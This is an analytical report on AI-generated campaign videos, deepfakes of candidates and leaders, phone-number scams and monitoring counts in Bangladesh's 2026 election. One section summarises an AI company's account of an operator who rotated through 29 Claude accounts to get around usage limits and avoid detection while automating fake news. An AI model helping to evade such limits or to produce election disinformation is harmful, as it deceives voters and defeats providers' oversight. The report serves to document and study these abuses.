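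Supporters of other parties responded with videos in the same format. In a pro-BNP clip, a character warns against voting for "merchants of religion". A Facebook user named Mamun Abdullah promoted the NCP and attacked both larger parties, and one of his videos reached 1.9 million views. Pages sympathetic to the Awami League called for a boycott and mocked the NCP as the "National Cheaters' Party". Supporters of Islami Andolon Bangladesh, another Islamist party, also used the format.

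The supporters also reposted each other's videos. A satire showing BNP members as petty extortionists first appeared on Abdullah's profile, and Jamaat supporters then posted it. Pro-Awami League pages republished attacks on BNP and Jamaat that rival campaigns had made. Toma identified each video's party partly from the page that posted it, which fails when the page copied the clip from an opponent. A video's wording can also be misleading. Toma lists the line "Jamaat is selling tickets to heaven" among the religious appeals for Jamaat, although it reads more like mockery.

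### Voters, police officers and children in January 2026

By January, the AI-generated voters were arguing about specific policies. BNP had proposed a "Family Card" for welfare payments, and the two sides' videos gave opposite accounts of it.

The old man in the market, one of the two opening examples in Abrar and Islam's report, speaks in support of BNP. He expects to receive an agriculture card and a health card as well as the family card, and to live his old age in peace with their help. The video presents a campaign promise as one poor man's hope, which a viewer may find harder to dismiss than the same promise from a candidate.

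A woman in one of the pro-Jamaat videos wears vermilion and *shakha-pola*, the bangles of married Bengali Hindu women. She says that if BNP's people come to the door with a family card, the public should meet them with brooms. She adds that voters know better now and have decided to support Jamaat. By presenting her as Hindu, the video also suggests that Hindus have nothing to fear from an Islamist government.

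Characters in other pro-Jamaat videos made that last point directly. One says, "We Hindus will vote for Jamaat the most," and adds that Hindus would be safer under Jamaat and that the leaders of the "other party" are thugs and extortionists. Viewers would not expect a Hindu to endorse Jamaat, which makes such an endorsement valuable to the party and an invented one especially misleading about its support.

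Police officers give the endorsements an official look. A female officer in khaki tells viewers that Jamaat is immensely popular and that foreign superpowers want it in power. A second officer offers a personal opinion that the country would be better off under the party. An earlier video also used a police officer. Tabassum's *Viral police officer’s statement about election survey is AI-generated* examines this 16-second clip, which was shared in a Facebook supporters' group on 7 December. In it, an officer cites a survey that gives Jamaat 190 seats, BNP 40 and the NCP 20. The clip had only 783 views when Tabassum wrote about it.

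The AI-generated street survey in which five of seven people favour Jamaat also presents the party as the likely winner. That impression could attract voters who want to back the winning side.

Some characters defended Jamaat's choice of allies, praising the party's "second sacrifice" in giving up seats to them and saying it would stand alongside the freedom fighters of 1971 and the "July warriors" of 2024. The mention of freedom fighters alludes to Oli Ahmad, a veteran of the independence war whose Liberal Democratic Party had joined the alliance. He was a useful ally because Jamaat had opposed Bangladesh's separation from Pakistan in 1971, and its opponents still held this against it.

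BNP supporters often used AI-generated children in their videos, some of them in clothes made with sheaves of paddy. One girl quotes Tarique Rahman as saying that the country belongs to the common people, and another says that hearing his name gives her hope. These videos rely on the apparent innocence of the children, who are as fictional as the police officer. Because children cannot vote, the videos don't misrepresent any voter's choice. Supporters also made an AI-generated Zaima Rahman speak words of praise.

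The pro-Jamaat side's attacks on opponents mostly portrayed BNP as a party of extortionists. Abrar and Islam report that the shopkeeper with the unpaid bills, who sells *parotta* (a fried flatbread), also says BNP men threaten to close his shop when he asks for money. The Daily Star found that on 13 January a page called Haque Television showed a fruit seller accusing BNP of planning to steal votes as the Awami League had done.

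Videos against Jamaat portrayed it as disloyal to the country. In one, a character in an imitation podcast says the party works for Pakistan. In another, Jamaat is accused of wanting to turn Bangladesh into Afghanistan after failing to turn it into Pakistan in 1971. A third appeals to fear through a young woman who would be more afraid of one Jamaat supporter following her than of a pack of dogs.

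Some videos attack a party by appearing to endorse it. Prothom Alo describes AI-generated women in bikinis who say they will vote for an Islamist party, which would embarrass the party among religious voters. A BNP supporter had posted a similar joke in June 2025.

The Hindu characters are sometimes harder to interpret. An AFP story in Malay Mail (2026) describes an AI-generated woman who says that Hindus have been told to vote for Jamaat or face exile to India. Based on the wording alone, this could be a smear that portrays Jamaat as a threat to minorities, or a threat meant to frighten Hindus into voting for it. Either way, real Hindus had reason to find it alarming.

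Abrar and Islam give examples of these themes but do not count them, so the themes cannot be ranked by frequency.

### The Uttorbongo Television page

Dismislab investigated one source, Uttorbongo Television, whose name means "North Bengal Television" and suggests a regional broadcaster. According to Rabbi, the page started in October 2021 as Human Help and became Help Mission the same day. It became Hum Bolo that December and has had its present name since July 2022. Its earlier posts were charity appeals and motivational messages, so some of its followers had presumably joined for reasons other than politics.

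The page probably began posting AI political videos on 15 December 2025, though accounts conflict. Rabbi gives that start date but dates an early video, in which an elderly woman promises her vote to Jamaat, to 12 December. Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh's politics*, which covers the same investigation, dates the woman's video to 15 December and calls it the first. The later date fits everything else in both articles, so 12 December is probably a mistake. Four more invented voters had appeared by the morning after her video. Both dates are within days of 11 December, when the election schedule was announced.

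| Posted | Invented speaker | Message | Reported views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December | Elderly woman | She will vote for Jamaat, not the Awami League's boat | Not given |
| 8 January | Hindu man | "We Hindus" will vote for the scales and should reject BNP | More than 1.6 million |
| 10 January | Woman with one arm | BNP leaders took her money for a disability card | Nearly 1 million |
| Not given | Fruit seller | Criticism of BNP | More than 8 million |

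Uttorbongo Television's 35 AI videos span at least the 27 days from 15 December to 10 January, so it posted at most 1.3 a day, compared with an average of 1.8 a day for the 21 pages in the larger count. Its output was therefore not unusually high, despite its large audience, and most of the views in the table came from one clip.

The evidence that AI made these videos is stronger than the evidence published for most of the January count. Dismislab checked videos from the page with Google's SynthID, which found the company's watermark and indicated that AI had created or edited both sound and picture. Jago News also reported visible errors behind the fruit seller, where a three-wheeled taxi changes into an impossible shape and a shop sign has meaningless Bangla lettering.

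The video of 10 January shows a woman with one arm missing. She says BNP leaders took money from her for a disability allowance card, never gave her the card, and threatened her when she asked for a refund. She says she will now vote for another party. By the evening of 18 January the video had about 55,000 reactions and 21,000 shares, Prothom Alo reported, and the page's following had grown from about 90,000 to 106,000.

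The woman closely resembled Rikta, a garment worker who lost an arm in 2013 when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Savar, near Dhaka. Prothom Alo reported only the likeness, but The Dissent, an investigative outlet whose fact-check Rabbi describes, found that the maker appeared to have used Rikta's image.

If the maker supplied a photograph of Rikta, the video is close to a deepfake of her, and viewers who half remembered her face from news coverage of the disaster would have had a reason to trust the speaker. If the maker typed only a description of a woman with one arm, the likeness could be a coincidence, but the witness accusing BNP would still be invented.

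Facebook's page information listed seven administrators, all in Bangladesh, which makes a foreign operation less likely. The listing does not show who they are or who, if anyone, paid them. They could be a team or one person with several accounts. Dawn's *Bangladesh election* counts the page among "Jamaat-aligned entities". The alignment is obvious from the videos, but it does not establish a connection to the party.

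### Supporters, earnings and the parties' answers

The people who have spoken about making these videos describe themselves as volunteers. In June 2025, Toma traced many of the clips to a page called Jamaat Shibir Supporters, whose name appeared in a watermark. The page's creators denied being centrally directed.

Abrar and Islam interviewed the administrator of three pages, who wanted an Islamic party in power. The administrator denied any direct financial motive but acknowledged that the pages earned money. Abrar and Islam do not report how much the pages earned or where the money came from. Someone who starts a page out of political conviction can also welcome the income, which gives them a reason to keep posting whatever draws an audience.

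An unpaid or self-financing campaign is plausible because such videos have become so cheap to make. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, the head of Dismislab's parent company, told AFP that free AI tools had made sophisticated fakes easier to create, Malay Mail reported. In India's 2024 election, by contrast, parties and candidates spent an estimated 50 million dollars on AI content, much of it through specialised start-ups, according to Toma. No comparable industry appears in the accounts from Bangladesh, though paid work could easily have gone unnoticed.

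Some party figures helped spread the videos, which they could benefit from without having commissioned them. Ishaq Khondoker, a member of Jamaat's central consultative council, had several AI campaign clips on his page in June 2025, when he was expected to stand for parliament in Noakhali-4. Toma found that other accounts tied to senior Jamaat leaders did the same, but found no official party page endorsing the campaign.

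Jamaat's head of publicity, Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, confirmed to Toma that the party had seen the videos. He denied that they belonged to "any organised campaign" and attributed them to "local media cells and supporters". He did not say whether a media cell meant a few friends with a Facebook page or a working part of a local party branch, so there could still have been some organisation behind the videos. He also said that Jamaat planned to make AI a formal part of its work and would announce more once its manifesto was ready.

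In January 2026 Zubair told Prothom Alo that AI attacks and disinformation targeted Jamaat more than anyone else, and that the Election Commission had not responded adequately when the party raised the matter. Jamaat was a frequent target, though it came a close second in a sample The Daily Star analysed. His complaint is compatible with Dismislab's findings, because a party can be attacked often while its supporters attack others.

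Neither Toma nor Abrar and Islam quote a BNP official about the pro-BNP videos or publish an interview with anyone who made them, so almost everything known about motives comes from Jamaat's side.

### What interviews and page records cannot establish

The volunteers' accounts may be true, but they are hard to check. People who had taken orders or money from a party would have good reason to deny it, since the election code forbids misleading AI content by parties, candidates and anyone acting for them. The one administrator who spoke to Dismislab may also differ from those who did not, and that interview covers only three pages, leaving 18 unexplained.

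Similar videos on many pages are weak evidence of a central plan. Supporters hear the same speeches and pick up the same accusations, and in June 2025 they even copied their opponents' clips. Two pages that both posted a video of a fruit seller verbally attacking BNP could have been working for the same client, or one could have imitated the other.

Activate Rights, a non-profit organisation, drew a bolder conclusion from its study of the period from 11 December to 16 February. It found that "coordinated narrative manipulation" was a structural feature of the election, as Lokmat Times (2026) reported from an article in The Daily Star. Its examples included AI-generated members of minorities. The videos support this description if "coordinated" means that many accounts promoted the same stories. Showing that someone directed those accounts would require further evidence, such as payments,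 instructions, or the same original files appearing on supposedly independent pages before publication.

Dismislab established common control only for the administrator's three pages. More of the 21 pages may have shared an owner, but public page information would not necessarily show it.

### A fake-news operation with usage records

Unlike fact-checkers, AI companies can see their customers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Bangladeshi operation that used Claude, the company's AI model, to write false news favouring the Awami League. The company traced the work to one person in Gaibandha, a northern district, who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

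The process was largely automatic:

1. A program named "fake_news_3.py" asked Claude for a batch of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions of pictures.
2. Other AI models probably made the pictures, since Claude could not generate images.
3. The operator's system turned the material into audio and video and stored it in online folders.
4. A second program scheduled the videos for publication on YouTube weeks or months ahead.

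Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 picture descriptions, or about 100 batches. The Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin's *আওয়ামী লীগের পক্ষে ভুয়া খবর ছড়ানোর নেটওয়ার্ক শনাক্ত, ২৯ অ্যাকাউন্ট বন্ধ* (2026) puts the activity at about 16 months. On those figures, the program ran only about once every five days on average, although the true output may have been higher.

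The operation may have ended before Dismislab's count began on 1 January. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. If the operation's 16 months ended when Anthropic intervened, it began between about August 2024 and April 2025 and would have been active during much of the long pre-election period.

The records also show what the operator intended, which can only be inferred in the Dismislab cases. The operator called the output "fake news", wanted it "hot and aggressive", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator hoped to use livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to reach rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. The stories accused BNP, Jamaat, student leaders and the interim government of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. A supporter who makes a video of an invented voter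 may see it as dramatised opinion, but this operator knew the stories were false and counted on people believing them.

Anthropic had much less information about what happened after the videos were published. It found videos matching the output on several Bangladeshi channels, but could not identify every channel that carried them and saw no evidence that they reached a wider audience. It nevertheless placed the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence campaign has spread. Category Two seems to fit better, since the company used it in a Malaysian case in the same report for activity on several platforms without evidence of reaching authentic communities.

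The company also found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work, and no evidence of state involvement, although some of the stories suited Indian interests. Google would hold the equivalent records for many of the January videos, because requests to Veo pass through its systems. Those records could show whether the 21 pages relied on a few accounts or many, but they might not show who had commissioned the videos, since a lone supporter and a paid contractor can type the same request.

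## Deepfakes of real candidates

Fact-checkers also found AI media that imitated real politicians. In two cases, independent candidates appeared to withdraw from the election, one the night before the vote and the other on polling day. Abdul Alim, a former member of Bangladesh's Election System Reform Commission, had asked in January what would happen if an AI video falsely announced a candidate's withdrawal, Prothom Alo reported.

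Bangladesh had already seen such a video on polling day in January 2024. It showed Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in Gaibandha-1, withdrawing and endorsing Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. Raso noted in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook* that the lips did not match the words and that the maker had taken the picture from Nigar's Facebook profile. Nigar's two pages, with about 4,000 and 6,500 likes, posted denials. Users had left comments such as "Good news" under one copy. The claim was somewhat plausible because the Awami League had withdrawn its own candidate there under a deal with the Jatiya Party.

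### False withdrawals in Narayanganj-2 and Khagrachhari

In the first of the 2026 videos, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur appeared to step aside in Narayanganj-2 for BNP's Nazrul Islam Azad and to ask for votes for the sheaf of paddy. Dismislab cited a SynthID watermark and Angur's denials in its refutation, which it published at 11:42 pm on 11 February, less than eight hours before the polls opened. Dismislab did not name the page that posted the fake or say how many people had seen it.

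According to ASM Ferdous Rahman in *Night of rumours*, a post in a Facebook group then claimed the reverse, that Azad had withdrawn in support of Angur.

On polling day, a Facebook page called Gen-Z Fighter posted a nearly three-minute video of a man who looked like Samiran Dewan, an independent candidate in Khagrachhari. The man said he had consulted his supporters and was withdrawing at the last moment. He asked all hill people to vote for the horse, the election symbol of another independent, Dharmajyoti Chakma. Another page, which had a call to vote for Dharmajyoti Chakma in its name, posted a 44-second extract.

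Neeti Chakma reports in *Dueling false claims circulate about Khagrachhari candidates’ withdrawal* that the voice sounded inconsistent and that DeepFake-o-Meter gave a 100 per cent probability of AI generation. The strongest evidence that Dewan was still a candidate was a video posted at 11:09 that morning by a verified page run in his support. In it, he said he was healthy and visiting polling centres.

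A second fake in Khagrachhari reversed the two men's roles. It was a photocard, a picture with a headline and a news outlet's logo, with the false news that Dharmajyoti Chakma had withdrawn and endorsed Dewan. CHTNews, the regional site whose name it carried, disowned it, and Chakma told his followers to keep voting for the horse, his ballot symbol.

| Time on 12 February | Event | Voting time left |
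|---|---|---|
| 7:30 am | The polls open | 9 hours |
| 11:09 am | Dewan's supporters post his video | 5 hours 21 minutes |
| 11:58 am | Dismislab refutes the claim about Dharmajyoti Chakma | 4 hours 32 minutes |
| 12:47 pm | Dismislab refutes both claims | 3 hours 43 minutes |
| 4:30 pm | The polls close | None |

Dismislab published its full report on 14 February, two days after the vote.

### Why a false withdrawal is hard to correct in time

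A candidate's denial settles such a claim, but it has to reach people before they vote. Dismislab refuted the claim about Dewan after more than half of the voting day had passed, and anyone who had switched to another candidate that morning could not vote again.

The denial also has to be more recent than the fake. A video of Dewan campaigning two days earlier would have proved nothing, since he could have changed his mind afterwards. His 11:09 video was useful because he spoke about visiting polling centres, which tied it to polling day.

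Even so, a voter who watched both videos would have seen what looked like the same man contradicting himself. A forged photocard is easier for a candidate to rebut, because most people will trust his own words over a headline about him. An AI video weakens that advantage because he appears to make the false claim himself.

Real confusion over alliances made rumours of withdrawals believable. In Chattogram-8, Jamaat backed the NCP's Jubairul Hasan Arif, but its own candidate had failed to withdraw his nomination. Social media posts then claimed that Arif had withdrawn in favour of the Jamaat candidate, and Arif held a press conference to deny it. Ferdous Rahman adds that verified Facebook pages often spread such rumours, so a verification badge gave voters little protection.

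Fact-checkers were under pressure, and Raso found that they checked more claims on 11 February than on any other day of the election period. The next day, Dismislab's first graphic about the Khagrachhari rumours wrongly included a post from a page called Indigenous Voice–CHT. The post had mentioned rumours of a withdrawal but had not announced one. Dismislab replaced the screenshot and apologised.

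In its log for 10 to 12 February, Dismislab recorded false withdrawal claims about at least eight candidates and identified AI videos only in the cases of Angur and Dewan. The other claims spread through ordinary posts or forged photocards, which are quicker to make. Several of the candidates they targeted also had to deny the claims publicly, and Kazi Mohammad Mofizur Rahman in Noakhali-2 did so live on Facebook.

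### Fake videos of Yunus, Khaleda Zia and two NCP candidates

Another AI-generated video showed Muhammad Yunus, the head of the interim government, postponing the election. It appeared in the nomination phase, between 30 December and 21 January. Raso writes that it "circulated widely" but does not give a view count or name the platform.

A separate false quotation, easily confused with this video, had Yunus saying that there would be no election on 12 February and that he wanted to stay in power for five years. In a third fabrication, an election commissioner suspended the vote. Raso (2026), in *Fake alliances, seat-sharing, and surveys shape election disinformation narratives*, reports that fact-checkers found both statements false and that such claims fed existing doubts about whether the election would take place.

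Yunus was not a candidate, but a postponement would have affected every constituency, so a fake of him could mislead far more voters than one of Angur or Dewan. There was also much more time to correct it, because at least three weeks passed between the nomination phase and the vote, which took place on schedule.

On 7 December, while BNP chair Khaleda Zia was in hospital, a YouTube channel called Nojorbondi short posted a fake clip in which she appeared to speak from her bed, asking the nation to vote wisely if she was no longer there and to reject any extortionist. The clip had more than 300,000 views when Afreen examined it (*Video of ailing Khaleda Zia asking for prayers from hospital is AI-generated*). Google's Gemini logo was visible in one corner, and neither the face nor the manner of speaking matched hers.

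BNP's opponents often accused the party of extortion, so the maker may have wanted to turn its dying leader's words against it, but the wording is too general to be sure. The clip ended with a request to subscribe to the channel, which suggests the purpose was at least partly to attract an audience.

A video showed NCP leaders Hasnat Abdullah and Sarjis Alam, both candidates for parliament, dancing shirtless in lungis, the wraparound garment many Bangladeshi men wear. It contained no false announcement. Prothom Alo determined that AI had generated the video but did not say who posted it or how many people watched it.

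Many viewers may have taken the dance as a joke, and showing that it was made with AI would do little to stop people laughing at the two men. Abdul Alim was more worried about their supporters, warning that a video humiliating a candidate could provoke violence. Prothom Alo did not report any violence over this video.

Deepfakes of Bangladeshi and foreign leaders also supported the banned Awami League. Global Voices describes videos of Sheikh Hasina making statements from exile that she never made, and one of the former Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad endorsing her as Bangladesh's legitimate leader. In March, after the vote, another video falsely quoted Tarique Rahman, by then prime minister, as saying the country needed Hasina again, according to BSS's *AI-generated video falsely attributing remarks to PM Tarique Rahman identified* (2026).

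### Zaima Rahman and her family

Some deepfakes flattered the people they imitated. AI-generated pictures showed Tarique Rahman digging a field beside a constituent and shaking hands with children at events he never attended. Abrar and Islam also found AI videos of his daughter, Zaima, promoting BNP and asking for votes. She was not a candidate. If the videos had any effect, they helped her party, but they still attributed words to her that she had not said.

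The false story that Zaima's family had adopted her late grandmother's aide, Fatema Begum, was also sympathetic. Fact-checkers found that Fatema had stayed on as Zaima's companion.

A related AI picture showed Fatema having dinner with the family. The page that first posted it, on 2 January, put an AI label in one corner. Other people cropped out the label, and many shared the picture as real, some with praise for Tarique Rahman (DigiBangla Tech's *Viral AI Image Falsely Claims Tarique Rahman's Family Dinner* (2026)).

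Other videos used the family to collect phone numbers. In one, an AI-generated Tarique Rahman promises every citizen 20,000 taka, about 160 US dollars, to mark the election. He then asks viewers to follow the page and post their number for bKash, a mobile payment service. In *Financial Fraud or Political Strategy?*, Munmun identified at least 13 Facebook pages and six groups that spread such material. The pages were created between 6 January and 7 February. One, named "Zaima Rahman 1M", had 5,500 followers.

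Thousands of users responded with their names, districts or phone numbers. The Dissent contacted people who had commented on one of the videos. Some said callers had asked them to send money first, and some had paid and lost it. Two users Dismislab contacted had received neither calls nor money.

Comments in which users posted their payment numbers are better evidence of belief than likes or friendly remarks, because posting a payment number in public is risky. Some of these users may still have doubted the offer but thought it worth a try.

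Sumon Rahman, a media scholar at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, thought the motive was financial. The requests for followers and payment numbers support this. The scheme could still harm BNP, most obviously through the video in which Zubaida Rahman offers financial help in return for votes. Viewers who believed it might have felt grateful to the party or concluded that its leading family was buying votes.

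### Claims about Mirza Abbas and Tasnim Jara

Abrar and Islam also list AI videos that falsely accused BNP's Mirza Abbas of involvement in the murder of Osman Hadi. They also list videos claiming that Tasnim Jara had left the NCP to join BNP, when Jara was standing in Dhaka-9 as an independent.

The report describes what the videos claimed about Abbas and Jara, but not whether either of them appeared to speak. An invented newsreader or voter could have made the same accusations. Without evidence that they imitated the two politicians, the videos are better treated as AI-generated disinformation than as deepfakes. The same caution applies to an Uttorbongo Television video attacking Tarique Rahman, which drew millions of views, according to Rabbi.

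Jara had been a target long before the campaign. Fatema Tabasum, also writing for Dismislab, analysed 62 Facebook posts from March to August 2025 that targeted Jara with edited images, forged photocards and AI-generated video and audio. Most used abusive or sexually suggestive language. The posts had about 7.4 million views in total, but this figure includes posts made without AI.

### Sexualised images of women candidates

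Activate Rights' study of the election found that people used generative AI to make explicit images of women candidates, according to the summary in IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026). The study also found that women received a disproportionate share of online abuse, although they were only four per cent of the candidates.

The news agency's summary supports the finding that such images existed. It does not give the number of images or compare the rates of abuse for women and men, so it cannot be used to estimate how many candidates the images affected.

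Explicit AI-generated videos of several women leaders had already circulated widely around the January 2024 election, according to Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024).

The abuse went beyond AI images. In Dhaka Tribune's *Female candidates face rising cyber harassment ahead of Bangladesh polls* (2026), several candidates described organised cyberbullying and threats meant to silence them. Dilshana Parul, the NCP candidate in Dhaka-19, was among those who spoke publicly (IANS, *Cyber abuse threats shadow women candidates in Bangladesh elections*, 2026).

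Few of the women turned to the police. The EU Election Observation Mission (2026) reported that only one activist had filed a complaint, and that most of the women candidates targeted apparently spoke about the abuse only to the media. The observers attributed this to low trust in the police's ability to investigate. They also found that few people knew digital harassment was a punishable offence.

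A woman who publicly denies that an explicit image is real may lead more people to look for it, and proving that it is fake does not undo the humiliation. Angur, by contrast, could deny that he had withdrawn and gain a little publicity for his campaign.

An earlier Activate Rights study describes more fully how such abuse affects its targets. Its researchers reviewed 64 fact-checks from August 2024 to September 2025 and identified 17 women who had faced persistent attacks, including AI-generated videos and manipulated images. Thirteen were targeted for their own prominence and four for their connection to a man in public life.

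One woman, who asked not to be named, said the attacks had extended to her family and created "constant pressure to withdraw from public engagement". She had begun to think carefully about every statement and appearance (Prothom Alo's *Online violence against women increases with their presence in political space*).

Minhaj Aman, who leads research at Activate Rights, said the study was meant to show that harassment escalates as women become politically visible. Its design cannot establish this, because the researchers selected persistent cases that fact-checkers had already verified and so had no comparable group of less visible women. The interviews better support a narrower claim, that some women who faced this abuse became more reluctant to speak in public.

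### What the case reports leave unknown

A good case report can establish that a particular fake existed and that its claim was false, but not how common such fakes were. Fact-checkers mostly find what people post publicly or report to them, so they could easily miss an explicit image sent through private messages, especially if the woman shown chose not to complain. Raso therefore writes that AI videos fabricated withdrawals by "at least" two candidates.

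The extract of the Dewan video appeared on a page that promoted Dharmajyoti Chakma, which suggests a motive. But Dismislab did not establish who ran the page or who made the video. Whoever ran the page may not have made the video, and Dharmajyoti Chakma may not have known about it. He was also the target of a false withdrawal claim.

The effect on the vote is even harder to determine. A view count for the Dewan video would include people outside Khagrachhari and people who had already voted. Researchers would need to know how many of his supporters saw the video, believed it and then voted for someone else or stayed at home.

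## What other monitors counted

The EU observers found 173 AI-generated videos across more than 1,100 Facebook and TikTok accounts. That is less than a quarter of the 807 that Dismislab found on 21 Facebook pages and the channels linked to them. Other teams counted 71, 72, 97 and 150 AI items, and Election Commission officials reportedly spoke of 86,000. The teams looked in different places and counted different things, which explains most of the gaps.

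### Counts based on lists of accounts

The EU Election Observation Mission monitored about 900 Facebook pages and, according to its main text, close to 300 TikTok accounts, although its sample table adds up to only 251. The table lists no YouTube channels. The mission recorded more than 500,000 posts. It chose accounts for their audience, their part in political debate and their party leaning, with similar numbers for the two main alliances. On Facebook, for example, it followed 60 unofficial pages supporting BNP and 60 supporting Jamaat or the NCP.

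More than half of the 173 videos promoted Jamaat, and about a fifth promoted BNP. The observers followed similar numbers of party accounts on each side, so the difference is not simply due to watching more Jamaat pages. This result is the best available evidence that Jamaat's supporters used AI video more than BNP's did. But a few very active pages could account for much of the difference, and the observers do not give figures for individual pages or explain how they recognised AI videos.

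The EU Election Observation Mission's totals also vary between its publications. Its *Preliminary Statement* (2026), issued two days after the vote, reported 161 videos, with the same party shares. It described the remaining videos as fabricated statements and cloned voices of politicians. The final report raised the number to 173. Its main text gives 23 million views and 478,000 shares, but its annex gives 27.8 million and nearly 490,000.

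The observers do not explain the difference. They may have collected the annex figures later, after the videos had gained more views. But the annex figures are 21 per cent higher for views and less than 3 per cent higher for shares, so a later collection date may not fully explain the difference.

The observers may have missed many AI videos, even if the higher total is right. Uttorbongo Television's fruit seller clip had more than 8 million views. If the observers counted it among their 173, the others averaged fewer than 90,000 views each on the lower total. If they did not count it, they missed one of the most-watched AI videos of the election. The 21 Facebook pages Dismislab studied posted 576 AI videos in 15 days, so the observers either did not follow most of those pages or overlooked most of their videos.

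Journalists at The Daily Star also started from a list of accounts, in their case 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups that the newspaper thought might spread disinformation or hate speech (Bubun and Ayon, 2026, *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters*). Between 14 December and 14 January, 19 of these accounts posted 97 AI items, most of them videos. Accounts that appeared to support Jamaat posted 50, pro-BNP accounts 30 and pro-Awami League accounts 17.

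Those party totals partly reflect which accounts were on the watchlist. According to Dawn's version of the newspaper's wider investigation, 25.57 per cent of the watched accounts (about 157) leaned towards Jamaat and 14.5 per cent (about 89) towards BNP. Jamaat's lead disappears when the totals are divided by the number of accounts, which gives 0.32 AI items per Jamaat-leaning account and 0.34 per BNP-leaning one.

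Even these averages mean little, because the journalists recorded AI items from very few of the watched accounts. Four pro-Jamaat pages posted 43 of that side's 50 items. A party's total therefore depended heavily on whether it had a few prolific supporters and whether the newspaper had found them.

Engagement was even more concentrated. The 97 items drew 1.6 million reactions, comments and shares within 24 hours of posting, and about 64 per cent of these went to 14 videos from Uttorbongo Television. A page called Next Insight Network received 97 per cent of the engagement with pro-BNP items. The pro-Awami League items received less than 1 per cent of all engagement.

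The journalists identified AI items by eye and with DeepFake-o-Meter, which gave 91 of the items an 88 to 99 per cent probability of being AI-generated and four others 73 to 79 per cent. One image scored 31 per cent, but the journalists judged it synthetic. These scores cover 96 of the 97 items.

Bubun and Ayon say that their list is not exhaustive, and Dismislab's count for Uttorbongo Television confirms this. Dismislab found 35 AI videos on that page over a largely overlapping period, while the newspaper found 14.

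For its wider investigation, the newspaper used the same watchlist and roughly the same month but counted only posts it classed as disinformation. It found 220, of which 58 were AI-made, compared with 97 AI items in its other count, which used different criteria. Of the 58, 27 came from pro-Jamaat accounts, 17 from pro-BNP accounts and 14 from pro-Awami League accounts.

### Counts based on debunked claims

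Counts from fact-checkers' archives differ because the archives include only posts that someone decided to check. Raso's dataset from nine organisations, with duplicates removed, contains 1,185 false political claims, 528 of them about the election. About 12 per cent of the election claims (roughly 63) involved AI, as did nearly 13 per cent of all the political claims (150).

Most false claims were made without AI. Photocards accounted for 54.5 per cent of the documented cases. Videos made up 30.3 per cent, and many of those were old or miscaptioned recordings. Nearly seven in ten of the AI-made election claims were videos.

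False claims peaked in the 48-hour silence period before the vote, when fact-checkers recorded 95 about the election. Only 11 AI cases on any political topic date from those two days. Raso suggests that short written claims and rumours were quicker to produce than synthetic pictures or video.

Eleven AI cases in two days is still a high rate. Based on Raso's percentages, there were about 1.8 AI cases a day before nominations opened, 1.4 during the nomination phase, 2.4 during the official campaign and 5.5 during the two-day silence period. AI cases made up about 10 per cent of all false political claims in those two days, slightly below the average for the whole period, because other falsehoods increased even faster.

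These figures cover what fact-checkers examined, not everything that circulated. The 45 per cent in Prothom Alo's *1,185 political disinformation cases in 72 days; 45pc linked to polls* (2026) is the election-related share of the political claims that the nine organisations debunked, although the article opens by describing it as a share of the disinformation spread on social media. Nobody knows the share for all disinformation.

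The counts differ widely for AI videos. According to Raso, the nine organisations debunked 89 distinct election falsehoods of every kind in the month from 16 December to 15 January, which includes all of Dismislab's 15 days. If 12 per cent of them involved AI, about 11 did, while Dismislab found 807 AI uploads in its 15 days. Some of those uploads were copies, and many made no claim that a fact-checker could refute.

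FactWatch, one of the nine organisations, also published its own analysis. Its research coordinator, Zulker Naeen, wrote in Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026) that the group debunked 94 cases of disinformation of all kinds between 11 December and 17 February. AI-generated content made up 16 per cent, or about 15 cases, only about four more than at Raso's rate of 12 per cent. Raso's dataset includes FactWatch's reports, so adding the two totals would count many cases twice.

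Global Voices cites an unnamed study of fact-checks that identified 72 cases of AI-manipulated content between December and February. BNP was the target in 47, Jamaat in 13 and the Awami League in six. The cases include AI-edited photocards with false quotations. The article describes synthetic images of politicians as the dominant tactic, whereas Raso found mostly video. The study may have used a broader definition of AI manipulation, since people can also forge photocards in ordinary image software.

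BanglaFact, the fact-checking team of the state-run Press Institute of Bangladesh, studied an earlier period. Its *AI-Generated Online Content Targeting Political Parties, Government, and Security Forces* (2025) covers 71 items from July to September 2025, of which 57 were videos and 14 were mainly images. The team selected items it considered likely to have political or social influence, mostly from published fact-checks, and added others through keyword searches. It could not include videos that were no longer online.

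Of the 71 items, 35 concerned political parties. Roughly 24 of those were about the Awami League, six about BNP, three about Jamaat and two about the NCP. Nearly all the Awami League items were favourable to the party, while those about other parties were mostly negative. All 12 items about the interim government were negative. BanglaFact belongs to a state institution and chose its sample by judgement, so it would be useful for an independent team to repeat the count.

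| Count | Period | Where the items came from | Unit | AI items | Party that comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrar and Islam | 1–15 January 2026 | 21 Facebook pages that regularly posted AI videos, and linked channels | Upload | 807 | Not given |
| EU Election Observation Mission | Election period, exact dates not given | About 900 Facebook pages and 251 to 300 TikTok accounts | Video | 173 | Jamaat, promoted in over half |
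| Bubun and Ayon | 14 December–14 January | 615 watched Facebook accounts | Post | 97 | Jamaat, whose supporters posted 50 |
| Raso | 11 December–20 February | Reports from nine fact-checking groups | Distinct false claim | 150 | Not given |
| Global Voices | December–February | Fact-checks | Case | 72 | BNP, targeted in 47 |
| FactWatch, in Dhaka Tribune | 11 December–17 February | FactWatch's own fact-checks | Case | About 15 | Not given |
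| BanglaFact | July–September 2025 | Mostly fact-checks, plus keyword searches | Video or image | 71 | Awami League, the subject of about 24 |

### Why different parties come first

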